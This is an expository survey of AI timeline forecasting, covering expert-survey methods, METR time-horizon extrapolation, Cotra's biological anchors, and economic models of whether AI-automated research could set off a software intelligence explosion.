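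None of these checks can detect a bias that is unrelated to the recorded characteristics. Two researchers with the same employer, region and citation count may differ in how seriously they take the subject, and the one who finds it silly may be more likely to ignore the invitation. When AI Impacts invited people who had declined the 2024 survey to explain why, only twelve did. Two mentioned wanting to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research.

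The median year in AI Impacts' 2023 survey moved thirteen years earlier, according to Grace and colleagues. The four publication venues added that year probably don't explain the shift, because respondents who had published at the original two venues gave answers very similar to those of the full sample. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, since the shift was statistically significant among people who supplied years (p = 0.0001).

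Asking the same people twice also rules out changes in the sample. Zhang and colleagues wrote to all 352 respondents from 2016, received 84 replies, and could match 49 of them to answers given in the same form three years earlier. On the original question about every task, these 49 people's combined date for even odds moved from 2062 to 2076, or from 46 years away to 57. The change was not statistically significant, and with so few people it may well be noise.

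Zhang and colleagues' new respondents in 2019 gave 2060, while the 2016 sample, reanalysed with Zhang and colleagues' own method, gave 2058. The dates are close even though the new respondents had an easier milestone, which should have produced an earlier date. It required machines to do only about 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Either opinion had shifted towards later dates and offset the effect of the easier milestone, or respondents paid little attention to the exact definition. AI Impacts warns that such rewording makes much of the 2019 data hard to compare with its own.

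### From three answers to one curve

The gamma curve that Grace and colleagues fit to each respondent's three points is the cumulative form of a density proportional to

t^(k−1) × e^(−t/θ)

where t is the number of years from the survey, k sets the shape of the curve and θ stretches it along the time axis. If F(t) is the resulting probability that the milestone has arrived by year t, the computer looks for the k and θ that minimise

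(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))²

where each p is the probability that goes with year t in the respondent's answers. The combined forecast for any year is then the plain average of everyone's F for that year.

A curve with two adjustable numbers can't always pass through three points. Adamczewski shows one respondent who gave the milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but whose fitted curve gives 99.98%, reducing the chance of a longer wait from one in ten to one in 5,000. He judges more than 15% of the fits extremely poor. Yet the combined forecast hardly changed when he replaced them with flexible curves that pass through all three points, presumably because most of the original fits were acceptable. The gamma curve also always climbs to 100% eventually, whatever the values of k and θ, so Grace and colleagues enter "never" as 100 million years.

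The method of combining the curves matters more. Averaging the years that people give doesn't work. In 2023, the mean estimate of the time until a 50% chance of full automation of labour was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70. Such a mean could arise even if fewer than one respondent in a hundred answered "never". Analysts therefore average the probabilities for each year, but there are several ways to do that.

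Suppose five people give the chance that a milestone arrives by 2040 as 90%, 80%, 40%, 10% and 1%. The mean is 44% and the median is 40%. A third method takes the geometric mean of the odds, where odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The five odds are 9, 4, 0.67, 0.11 and 0.01. The fifth root of their product is about 0.49, which corresponds to a probability of 33%.

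Now suppose that the most sceptical of the five changes their forecast from 1% to 0.1%. The mean stays at 44% and the median at 40%, but the geometric mean of odds falls to 23%. That fall is justified if the sceptic knows enough to tell a one-in-a-hundred chance from a one-in-a-thousand chance, in which case the mean and the median discard valuable information. If the sceptic is merely overconfident, the geometric mean gives one person far too much influence. A forecast of 0% would reduce the combined forecast to zero, whatever the other four thought.

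Adamczewski could not apply the geometric mean directly to the AI Impacts data because in almost any year many of the individual curves are practically at 0% or 100%. He had to cap the extreme values first, and the result depended heavily on the cap. The plain mean gave about the same result as the geometric mean with caps at roughly 10% and 90%. Such caps assume that no respondent can be trusted to hold a stronger opinion, which is odd in a survey that asks half of its respondents for their 10% and 90% dates.

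He prefers the median to the mean, though he has very low confidence that it is an improvement. In every case he examined, the median curve starts below the mean curve and later overtakes it. This happens because a minority gives high probabilities for the early years, which raises the mean but not the median, while a minority of doubters keeps the mean lower in the late years. The choice therefore affects the two ends of a forecast more than its middle, and the mean gives a higher chance of very early arrival.

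The 2019 survey showed the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues took the median k and the median θ across respondents and drew one curve from them, citing evidence that this produces more accurate forecasts. Their curve was steeper than the one from averaging probabilities, but both reached 50% at almost the same date.

No average describes respondents' forecasts of full automation of labour well. Adamczewski found that their probabilities for 2080 and 2100 form two clusters, one near zero and one near 100%. The mean falls between the clusters, where few respondents are, and the median can jump from one cluster to the other if a few people change their minds.

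Adamczewski's own summary of the 2023 survey pools the answers about tasks and occupations, with equal weight for each. The median curve reaches 20% in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103. The middle half of the individual curves runs from 1% to 60% for 2048. He argues that people will remember only one date, and that publishing two lets them pick the one they like. Pooling is open to the objection that 2073 lies between two very different answers and depends on weighting them equally, but AI Impacts already does the same thing when it merges the two forms of the question into 2047. Adamczewski acknowledges that a purist might call expert opinion on this subject undefined or unstable, because it changes so much with the question.

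### Forecasting what other experts will say

In late 2025, a dispute arose over a survey question that many readers, and probably some respondents, had misread. The Forecasting Research Institute had shown its panel three scenarios for AI in 2030, called slow, moderate and rapid progress. Its report said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario, in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in days or weeks.

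The panel had not given that probability. Bouchard (2025) pointed out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that the experts had predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030. A predicted share of votes is not a probability, since a candidate forecast to receive 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning.

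The blogger titotal worked out the difference in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts* (LEAP is the panel's acronym). Imagine an expert who thinks rapid progress is 23% likely. She expects the panel to recognise it with 90% probability if it happens, and to choose "rapid" mistakenly with 20% probability if it doesn't. Her probability that the panel will choose "rapid" is

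0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 ≈ 0.36

or 36%, well above her probability that progress will be rapid.

When experts predict a share of votes, their best answer also depends on the scoring rule. Suppose the same expert thinks 90% of panellists will choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% if it isn't. If the rule penalises the square of the error, as the institute's did, the best answer is the average of the two outcomes weighted by probability, again about 36%. The best answer would be the median outcome, 20%, if the rule penalised the plain size of the error. Under these assumptions, an expert who understood the institute's question perfectly and answered 23% would believe that rapid progress was only about 4% likely.

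Probably few panellists did this calculation. The question and its scenarios took up three and a half pages, with no reminder at the end of what the panel had to predict. At least one superforecaster has admitted to misreading it. Some answers are probably plain probabilities of rapid progress and others are predicted votes, and nobody can now separate them.

By 2 December 2025 the institute had corrected its report to give the result as a prediction that 23% of panellists would choose the rapid scenario. Its researchers defended the design, arguing that people in 2030 may disagree about whether progress was rapid, but the institute can still count their votes and use the result to score its forecasters and reward accuracy. They also argued that the error had little effect on the report's main findings, each of which rests on several questions, and titotal accepted that.

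Bouchard also objected that respondents could not choose anything slower than the slow scenario, in which AI can already handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. Seeing this as the minimum may have raised their expectations. One of the report's authors replied that anyone expecting slower progress could choose the slow scenario as the best match, and that some panellists thought AI had already reached it. If panellists disagreed about what AI could do in 2025, their 2030 votes will partly reflect how they judge existing systems, not just how far AI has advanced.

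titotal suggests asking experts directly how likely each scenario is, and then asking separately how the panel will vote. The institute could score the second answer when 2030 comes, and readers would have the first without having to work backwards from a prediction about other people.

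## How uncertainty about growth becomes uncertainty about the date

A forecaster who extrapolates an exponential trend has to choose three numbers: the present level of some quantity, its doubling time, and the threshold. The wait is then the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings that remain:

years to the milestone = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ present level)

People disagree about all three numbers, and some of these disagreements move the date much more than others.

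### Errors in the threshold and errors in the rate

Suppose two forecasters agree about the present level and the doubling time, but one thinks the milestone requires a thousand times as much as the other does. A thousand is about 2¹⁰, so the forecaster with the higher requirement expects the milestone about ten doublings later. If the quantity doubles every two years, their dates are about twenty years apart. If it doubles every six months, they are only about five years apart. Underestimating the present level delays the forecast date as much as overestimating the requirement by the same factor, because the number of doublings needed depends only on the ratio of the two.

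Faster growth therefore brings the date forward and narrows the spread in years. If the doubling time halves, a forecaster who expected to wait ten years now expects five, and one who expected forty now expects twenty. The gap between them shrinks from thirty years to fifteen, although the longer wait is still four times the shorter one. Forecasters' dates can move closer together after a period of fast growth even if none of them has changed their mind about the threshold.

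An error in the doubling time is multiplied by the number of doublings left. With ten doublings left, each extra month of doubling time delays the milestone by ten months, and with forty left, by forty months. Disagreements about the growth rate therefore matter less as the threshold gets closer. Disagreements about the threshold itself don't shrink in this way, because two forecasters whose thresholds differ by a factor of a thousand remain about ten doublings apart until the quantity reaches the lower one.

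Uncertainty about the rate also stretches the late end of a forecast more than the early end. If ten doublings remain and the best guess is two a year, the expected wait is five years. At three doublings a year it would be 3.3 years, and at one a year it would be ten. The two errors in the rate are equally large, but one brings the date forward by less than two years and the other delays it by five. At half a doubling a year the wait would be 20 years, and at a tenth of a doubling it would be 100.

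A forecaster who thinks growth might nearly stop can easily get an infinite average wait. This happens whenever the probability density of the growth rate stays above zero as the rate approaches zero. The median wait remains finite as long as growth is more likely than not to continue at a reasonable speed.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, publishes the trend that many recent forecasters put into this formula. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and then has AI agents attempt the same tasks. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation then fits a logistic curve to each agent's results. One way to write such a curve is

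p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success at a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so it is not 50% on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times also come from people new to the project, who need longer than an experienced employee would.

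In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates using 228 tasks instead of 170. The horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Later readings put the doubling time at about four months. Dror Poleg, who charts a results file with observations up to April 2026, gives METR's fitted doubling time as about 129 days since 2023. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review report, also gives four months.

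These doubling times differ mainly because they are measured from different years. METR's confidence interval for the trend since 2023 is 107 to 161 days. Starting in 2024 gives a doubling time below that range, and starting in 2019 gives one above it. Forecasters have to judge which years are still a useful guide to the future, and statistics offer limited help. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, compares eight kinds of curve by how well they predict results left out of the fit. On METR's horizons and two other measures, the best predictions came from fitting separate trends to ordinary models and to "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The reasoning models improved two to three times as fast. But several curves that keep steepening predicted the data nearly as well, so Epoch AI could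 not settle on one growth rate.

The table applies the formula to METR's horizon, starting from 16 hours.

| Threshold | Doublings needed | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every four months | Doubling every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 0.8 years | 1.1 years | 1.8 years |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 1.7 years | 2.3 years | 3.7 years |
| A thousand working years (2 million hours) | 16.9 | 4.1 years | 5.6 years | 9.1 years |

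The thresholds are illustrations, and nobody has shown that any of them corresponds to superintelligence. METR counts a task as long only if it is a coherent project, not a collection of short problems, so a thousand-working-year task would have to be something like a single research programme that occupies 250 people for four years.

The choice of threshold affects the wait more here than the choice of growth rate. Each wait is 2.2 times as long at the slowest rate as at the fastest, but five times as long for the highest threshold as for the lowest. Even so, the highest threshold is 12,000 times the lowest and is reached only 3.3 years later at the fastest rate, or a little over seven years later at the slowest.

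The starting point of 16 hours is a lower bound. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, it warned that its Time Horizon 1.1 tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. The waits in the table therefore run from the spring of 2026 at the latest. If the true level was already 32 hours, every wait is one doubling time shorter, and if it was 64 hours, every wait is two doubling times shorter. In November 2026 METR released an update with much longer tasks. Measurement errors also affect the level more than the rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way but changed the doubling times by less than 10%.

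For other kinds of work, the starting point may be much lower. METR found similar exponential trends in several other fields but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. In a field where the horizon is a hundred times shorter but grows at the same rate, AI would reach any given threshold 6.6 doublings later. The delay is 1.6 years if the horizon doubles every 89 days, or 3.6 years if it doubles every 196 days.

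OpenAI's figures for its own research show a smaller gap. According to its *Research acceleration* update of November 2026, agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. That suggests a 50% horizon of roughly two hours, three doublings below 16 hours, which would add about a year to each wait in the four-month column. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that the 80% horizon on such work is also growing much more slowly than METR's chart implies. If he is right, the table's waits are too short because they start from too long a horizon and assume that it grows too fast.

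The table also assumes that the rate stays constant, although it may already be changing: METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

### Choosing a quantity with a clearer threshold

The AI Futures Project used METR's horizon to forecast an "automated coder", meaning AI good enough that a leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain that they wanted an alternative to this method because nobody knows which horizon would be long enough for an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon would be. Someone who thinks no finite horizon would be long enough can't get a date from the trend.

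Their preferred alternative is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so they subtract 1 and extrapolate the rest. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates are a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months for the part above 1, and a threshold of 20. The time remaining is then

5 months × log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

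which, counted from August 2026, leads to May 2028.

Changing the measured quantity has moved much of the uncertainty from the threshold to the starting point, the present uplift. Raising the threshold from 20 to 32, the figure in the project's full model, would delay the date by less than four months. But the present uplift is hard to measure. A METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2, and METR thinks these figures are too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees, who may be biased the other way, reported an average of 4 in an internal survey. With Kokotajlo's other two numbers unchanged, an uplift of 4 gives an automated coder in autumn 2027, while 1.04, which he regards as roughly a lower bound, gives spring 2030.

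### The biological anchors model

Before METR had a time horizon to extrapolate, the best-known forecast of this kind was based on computing power. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra asked when someone could afford enough computation to train "transformative AI", meaning AI with an impact at least as profound as that of the Industrial Revolution. She measured computation in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and set her threshold at the number that training would take with the methods of 2020.

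Nobody knew that number, so she used the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation it took to produce one. She called the several reasonable answers anchors. Epoch AI's summary of the report gives these medians and weights for them.

| Anchor | What it assumes about the training needed | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much computation as one brain performs from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
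| Neural network, short horizon | A network with the brain's processing power, learning from feedback that takes up to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | The brain's processing power, with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same network, with feedback that takes up to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same network, with feedback that takes up to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
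| Evolution | As much computation as all nervous systems have performed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Cotra reserved the remaining 10% for the possibility that every anchor is far too low. In three of the rows, "horizon" means how much experience a system needs before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse, which is different from METR's use of the term. Cotra considered this horizon the largest source of uncertainty in the model, with plausible values from one second to a billion seconds.

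The lowest and highest anchors, lifetime and evolution, are thirteen orders of magnitude apart, or about 43 doublings. To convert doublings into years, Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, and that spending on the largest training runs would double every two years after 2025. The effects of these trends multiply, so their doublings per year add up to about 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 1.3. At that rate, the evolution anchor's date is about 33 years later than the lifetime anchor's.

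The formula also roughly reproduces her central date. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. Added from the top of the table, the weights reach the halfway point in the medium-horizon row, at 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. Reaching that level takes 38 doublings, or 29 years at 1.3 doublings a year, which gives 2049. The full model uses faster growth before 2025 and limits later growth, partly by capping spending at 1% of the largest economy's output. It gives a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and 90% only after 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050.

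Critics understandably focused on the anchors. The evolution anchor rests on a guess that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any one time and that each computed about as much as a nematode worm. But the blogger Scott Alexander concludes in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that the anchors did little harm, because the extreme ones roughly cancel out and removing everything except a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result.

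The error in the growth rate distorted the forecast far more. Alexander cites a comparison by John Crox, who found that Cotra's model had assumed 3.6-fold yearly growth in effective compute, which combines the amount of computation with algorithmic efficiency. (That is more than 1.3 doublings a year, presumably because it covers the surge in spending she expected before 2025.) Actual growth was 10.7-fold a year. Covering 38 doublings takes about 21 years at the assumed rate and 11 at the actual one. Crox put the newer figures into a later version of the model, by Tom Davidson, and got a date of 2030.

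Most of the error came from algorithms. Cotra had assumed that they would become about 30% more efficient each year, but they became three times as efficient each year. Her main source was a study of image classifiers, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate than this because she thought that progress on a narrow, well-defined test would overstate progress on general AI. Later research found much faster gains on harder tasks. She had warned in the report that she had spent less time on this input than on any other, but readers could not tell from the 2050 date how much it depended on this input.

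This kind of error was hard to notice because Cotra's model gave the threshold a very wide probability distribution but used single values for important growth rates. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that these single values made the model overconfident. A distribution of rates would have widened the late tail and given more probability to early dates. According to Alexander, the original model gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as what he considers the current median.

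Faster growth has also made the dispute over anchors matter less. At 10.7-fold growth a year, the thirteen orders of magnitude between the extreme anchors take less than thirteen years to cross, instead of the 33 implied by Cotra's long-run rates, though that is still more than a decade. Holden Karnofsky agrees with most of the criticisms he has heard, but argues in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that the method is useful for setting limits on plausible dates.

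In 2020, Cotra gave transformative AI about a 15% chance by 2036, with a median of about 2050. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) raised the chance by 2036 to 35% and moved her median to 2040. Two of her reasons lowered the threshold, because she now thought that less capable AI could be transformative and that training with short horizons might be enough. She had also seen faster progress than she expected. However, her chance by 2050 rose only to 60%. She put 15% of her probability between 2036 and 2040 but only 10% between 2040 and 2050, which left 40% beyond 2050.

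### Spread within one forecaster

In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, which leaves 25% for later or never. The middle half of his probability therefore covers 18 years, seven before the median and eleven after it.

If METR's trend continues, he expects AI to reach human level near the early end of his range, and AI that improves itself could bring the date forward further. The later dates allow for the trend to slow down or fail to lead to human-level AI for several reasons: a shortage of computing power from around 2028, a lack of training data at the top of the human range, or some weakness in present systems that their other faults still hide. The probability he gives to dates after 2045 mostly reflects the possibility that he is "fundamentally wrong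 about everything", which can't be expressed as a slightly longer doubling time.

To forecast superintelligence, Alexander also estimates how long AI will take to go from AGI to surpassing the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. He gives a 25% chance that this will happen within a year, 50% within four years and 75% within ten. He names some of the same obstacles for reaching AGI and for this second step, such as shortages of computing power, so if AGI arrives late, superintelligence will probably take longer to follow. This makes the tail of late dates longer than it would be if the two waits were independent, because a late AGI would then often be followed by a quick second step that partly offset the delay.

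Much of the disagreement among the AI Futures Project's three forecasters is in that tail. These are the dates they gave in August 2026 for an automated coder, assuming that companies go as fast as technically feasible.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
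| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland work together, share a model and have seen much the same evidence. Their 10% dates are within five months of each other and their medians within about two years, but their 90% dates are four decades apart. Kokotajlo is nearly sure that the present trend will take AI past the threshold, while Lifland sees a 10% chance that getting there will take more than forty years.

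## What the experts disagree about

Kokotajlo and Lifland disagree mostly about how likely the late dates are, but Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, disagree about the next three years. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel spoke to both of them in late November 2026 in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Kokotajlo thought companies were slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, and that progress would then probably accelerate a lot. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

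Erdil attributes most of his difference with Kokotajlo to one idea, the software-only singularity. In this scenario, the supply of chips and real-world data stays roughly fixed, but better AI could use them more efficiently to do AI research, which would produce better AI, and so on through many orders of magnitude, until perhaps ten years of progress fit into six months. Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance over the next three years because he thinks the evidence doesn't justify more. Kokotajlo gives it over 50%. Patel had expected a debate but found they agreed on a lot, including that even Erdil's figure is high enough to call for a serious plan.

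### Does AI research by AI compound?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a standard economic model of innovation. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that when A doubles, a company needs half as much computation to train a system of the same ability. Let L be the amount of research labour. Apart from a constant, software then improves at the speed

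dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1−β)

where λ measures how much additional researchers help, and β measures how much harder improvements become as researchers use up the easy ones. Dividing by A gives the growth rate, L^λ × A^(−β). If β is positive and the number of researchers stays the same, growth slows down. Industries from agriculture to semiconductors have followed this pattern and needed more and more researchers to keep up a steady pace.

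AI could supply those researchers. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips might run twice as many AI researchers. If L therefore grows in proportion to A, the growth rate varies as A^(λ−β), and progress speeds up if λ is larger than β, that is, if r = λ/β exceeds 1.

The table shows what happens when β is 0.5. The middle columns give times as multiples of the first doubling. The last column assumes that software efficiency initially triples every year, so that the first doubling takes 7.6 months.

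| r | First ten doublings | Next ten doublings | All twenty, in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 7.5 | 3.7 | 7 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 10 | 13 |
| 0.8 | 13.9 | 27.9 | 26 |

Twenty doublings make software about a million times as efficient. A forecaster who thinks r is 1.2 expects this to take seven years, while one who thinks r is 0.8 expects it to take 26. The gap widens with further doublings, because at 0.8 each one takes longer than the last, while at 1.2 all of them together would take less time than the first five.

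Most current estimates of r are above 1, but they are uncertain. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, with very wide uncertainty that includes values below 1. They warn that the available measures of research inputs and outputs are very imperfect. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a value of about 1.25 from earlier work on several kinds of software. Erdil was the lead author of that earlier work, so a low estimate of r is probably not the main reason for his doubts.

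Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use a range of 1.2 to 1.9 for r to calculate what would happen once AI does all AI research. The group includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, it would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

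That is a much faster acceleration than the table shows. The ratio r determines whether progress speeds up, but the difference λ − β determines how quickly. If software initially triples every year, a tenfold speed-up in 18 months requires a difference of about 0.55, whereas the difference in the table's top row is 0.1. Two forecasters could therefore agree that r is 1.2 and still expect explosions of very different speeds. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, gave a 60% chance that an explosion would compress more than three years of progress into less than one year, and a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years of progress into that time.

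These calculations all concern a future in which AI does the research, but Cunningham and colleagues also ask how close the loop is to sustaining itself now. They estimate that software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, which puts r at about 1. In that case, progress can keep accelerating without more chips or people only if each doubling of software efficiency also doubles effective research effort. A doubling of efficiency is worth about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score, so each point has to add about 15% to research effort.

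They estimate the actual figure at 9%. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) and Claude Opus 4.8. Over roughly the same period, the speed-up that the company's engineers reported from using AI rose from about nothing to a factor of four, or about 9% per point. At that rate, doubling software efficiency increases research effort by only about half, so AI speeds up research but can't keep progress accelerating by itself.

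Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold speed-up is very likely an overestimate, and engineering is only part of research, so the true figure may be well below 9%. But an average since early 2025 would hide any recent rise, and they think the return per point has been increasing. The required 15% is also uncertain. If r were 1.9, the top of Ho and Whitfill's central range, about 8% per point would be enough, and the loop would already be just strong enough to sustain itself. METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), which shares two authors with the paper, calls the calibration "very loose". The calibration is useful mainly because it restates a vague dispute in terms of a number that companies could measure.

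### Are present methods enough?

Many researchers think superintelligence needs something nobody has invented yet. In the Cybernews poll, 70% of respondents said it would take a technological breakthrough. A forecaster who believes this can't predict a date by extending current trends, because those trends describe how quickly existing methods improve.

Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, but in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) he makes part of the sceptics' case. He has argued for a year and a half that AI models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive. He thinks people who look at GPT-6 and conclude that it could automate all white-collar work have a naive idea of what automating a job involves.

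These views are consistent if AI can help to invent whatever is missing, as Kokotajlo believes it can. He accepts that present systems learn inefficiently from data, but expects many such limitations to disappear fairly quickly once AI has taken over AI research and sped it up. Chan, Winter and colleagues likewise include entirely new approaches to AI among the software advances that automated researchers might produce. On this view, present methods only have to produce an AI researcher good enough to develop the methods that lead to superintelligence.

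Sceptics reply that improving a known method differs from inventing a new one. Cunningham and colleagues describe a possible future in which AI agents keep raising benchmark scores but remain poor at making the breakthroughs that would let models learn efficiently in unfamiliar settings. They also report that AI working alone to make an algorithm more efficient may quickly reach diminishing returns. If that is typical, more AI researchers would mostly exhaust the easy improvements faster.

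There is some evidence that AI can do the more creative parts of research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of decisions made during AI research. Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. Other studies have found that reviewers rate AI-generated research ideas highly, and that AI is sometimes better than experts at predicting which ideas will work. An automated system has also written a paper that passed peer review for a workshop, though workshops usually have lower standards than the main conference.

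None of this involves a new approach to AI. Choosing well between two possible next steps is a research skill, but someone first has to think of the steps. Chan, Winter and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging problems, which experienced people can solve in hours or days. The evidence is weakest for the skill that matters most to this dispute. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that most benchmarks cover software engineering and provide little evidence about coming up with ideas or deciding which to pursue.

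### Do chips, power, data and experiments set the pace?

AI researchers have to test even their best ideas, and in Erdil's scenario the number of chips available for testing is fixed. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, examine whether more thinking can replace more experiments. They use the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is high when one input can easily replace the other. Their conditions for a software-only explosion can be rewritten in terms of r and β.

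| Can thinking replace computation? | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Easily (σ above 1) | r is above 1 |
| To some extent (σ equal to 1) | r is above 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight of computation in research |
| Poorly (σ below 1) | β is below 0, so improvements get easier as software advances |

If computation and thinking have equal weight, γ is 0.5 and r has to exceed 2, which is higher than any of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates. The condition in the bottom row is even stricter. If it held, a constant number of human researchers could set off an explosion without help from AI. So if thinking is a poor substitute for experiments, the estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 don't support an explosion.

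Nobody knows σ. Whitfill and Wu tried to infer it from how AI companies responded to changes in the relative cost of researchers and computation, but their results were inconclusive. The answer depends largely on how big an experiment has to be. According to Chan, Winter and colleagues, the limited data suggest that a software-only explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. A small experiment may reveal little about what works in a model thousands of times larger. But researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and a huge AI workforce might improve these predictions.

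AI companies behave as if experiments matter. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of the computation OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, and that the rest went largely into experiments. Chan, Winter and colleagues respond that progress would probably slow dramatically if today's human researchers were ten times fewer or slower, so having far more of them should speed it up. This argument is persuasive about the value of researchers at present, but less so about the value of millions more, who may not have enough computation to run their experiments.

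Software improvements may depend on large amounts of computation. Cunningham and colleagues discuss research by Hans Gundlach and others, who estimate that software for training language models has become about 2.5 times as efficient each year at the largest scale but only 1.5 times at small scale. As an extreme case of this dependence, they suppose that capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the software and T is the amount of training computation. If T is fixed at 100, better software raises capability until A also reaches 100. After that, capability stays at 10,000 however good the software becomes, and further progress requires more chips.

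Electricity may limit how fast AI computing can grow, even as more chips are made. The world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expects the capacity of very large data centres to rise from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 gigawatts in 2030, or only about 17% a year. Chips will do more with each watt, and AI will probably take up a larger share of these data centres, but those two changes seem unlikely to make up the whole difference for long. Local opposition is another obstacle. Cunningham and colleagues cite at least 20 American data-centre projects that developers cancelled because of it in the first three months of 2026.

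AI can also help loosen these limits, because better systems earn more money, which pays for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their fullest model but expect it to be slower than the software loop. A company can use a better model for research almost immediately, but a data centre takes years to build.

Chan, Winter and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is also growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress beyond 2028. Developers have partly avoided this problem in mathematics and coding by letting models make many attempts and learn from the ones that pass an automatic check. Much of AI research allows similar checks, so a shortage of human writing might slow it less than it slows biology, where feedback often has to come from a laboratory.

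Finally, some steps take time. The largest training runs can last three months or more. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that economic models of the feedback loop make an infinite rate of progress look easier to reach than it is. Reaching it requires the time for each trip around the loop to shrink rapidly towards zero. If every new generation of AI took at least three months, there could be at most four a year, and this mathematical singularity could not occur, though growth could still be faster than exponential. Companies can also shorten the loop by improving a finished model without retraining it from scratch.

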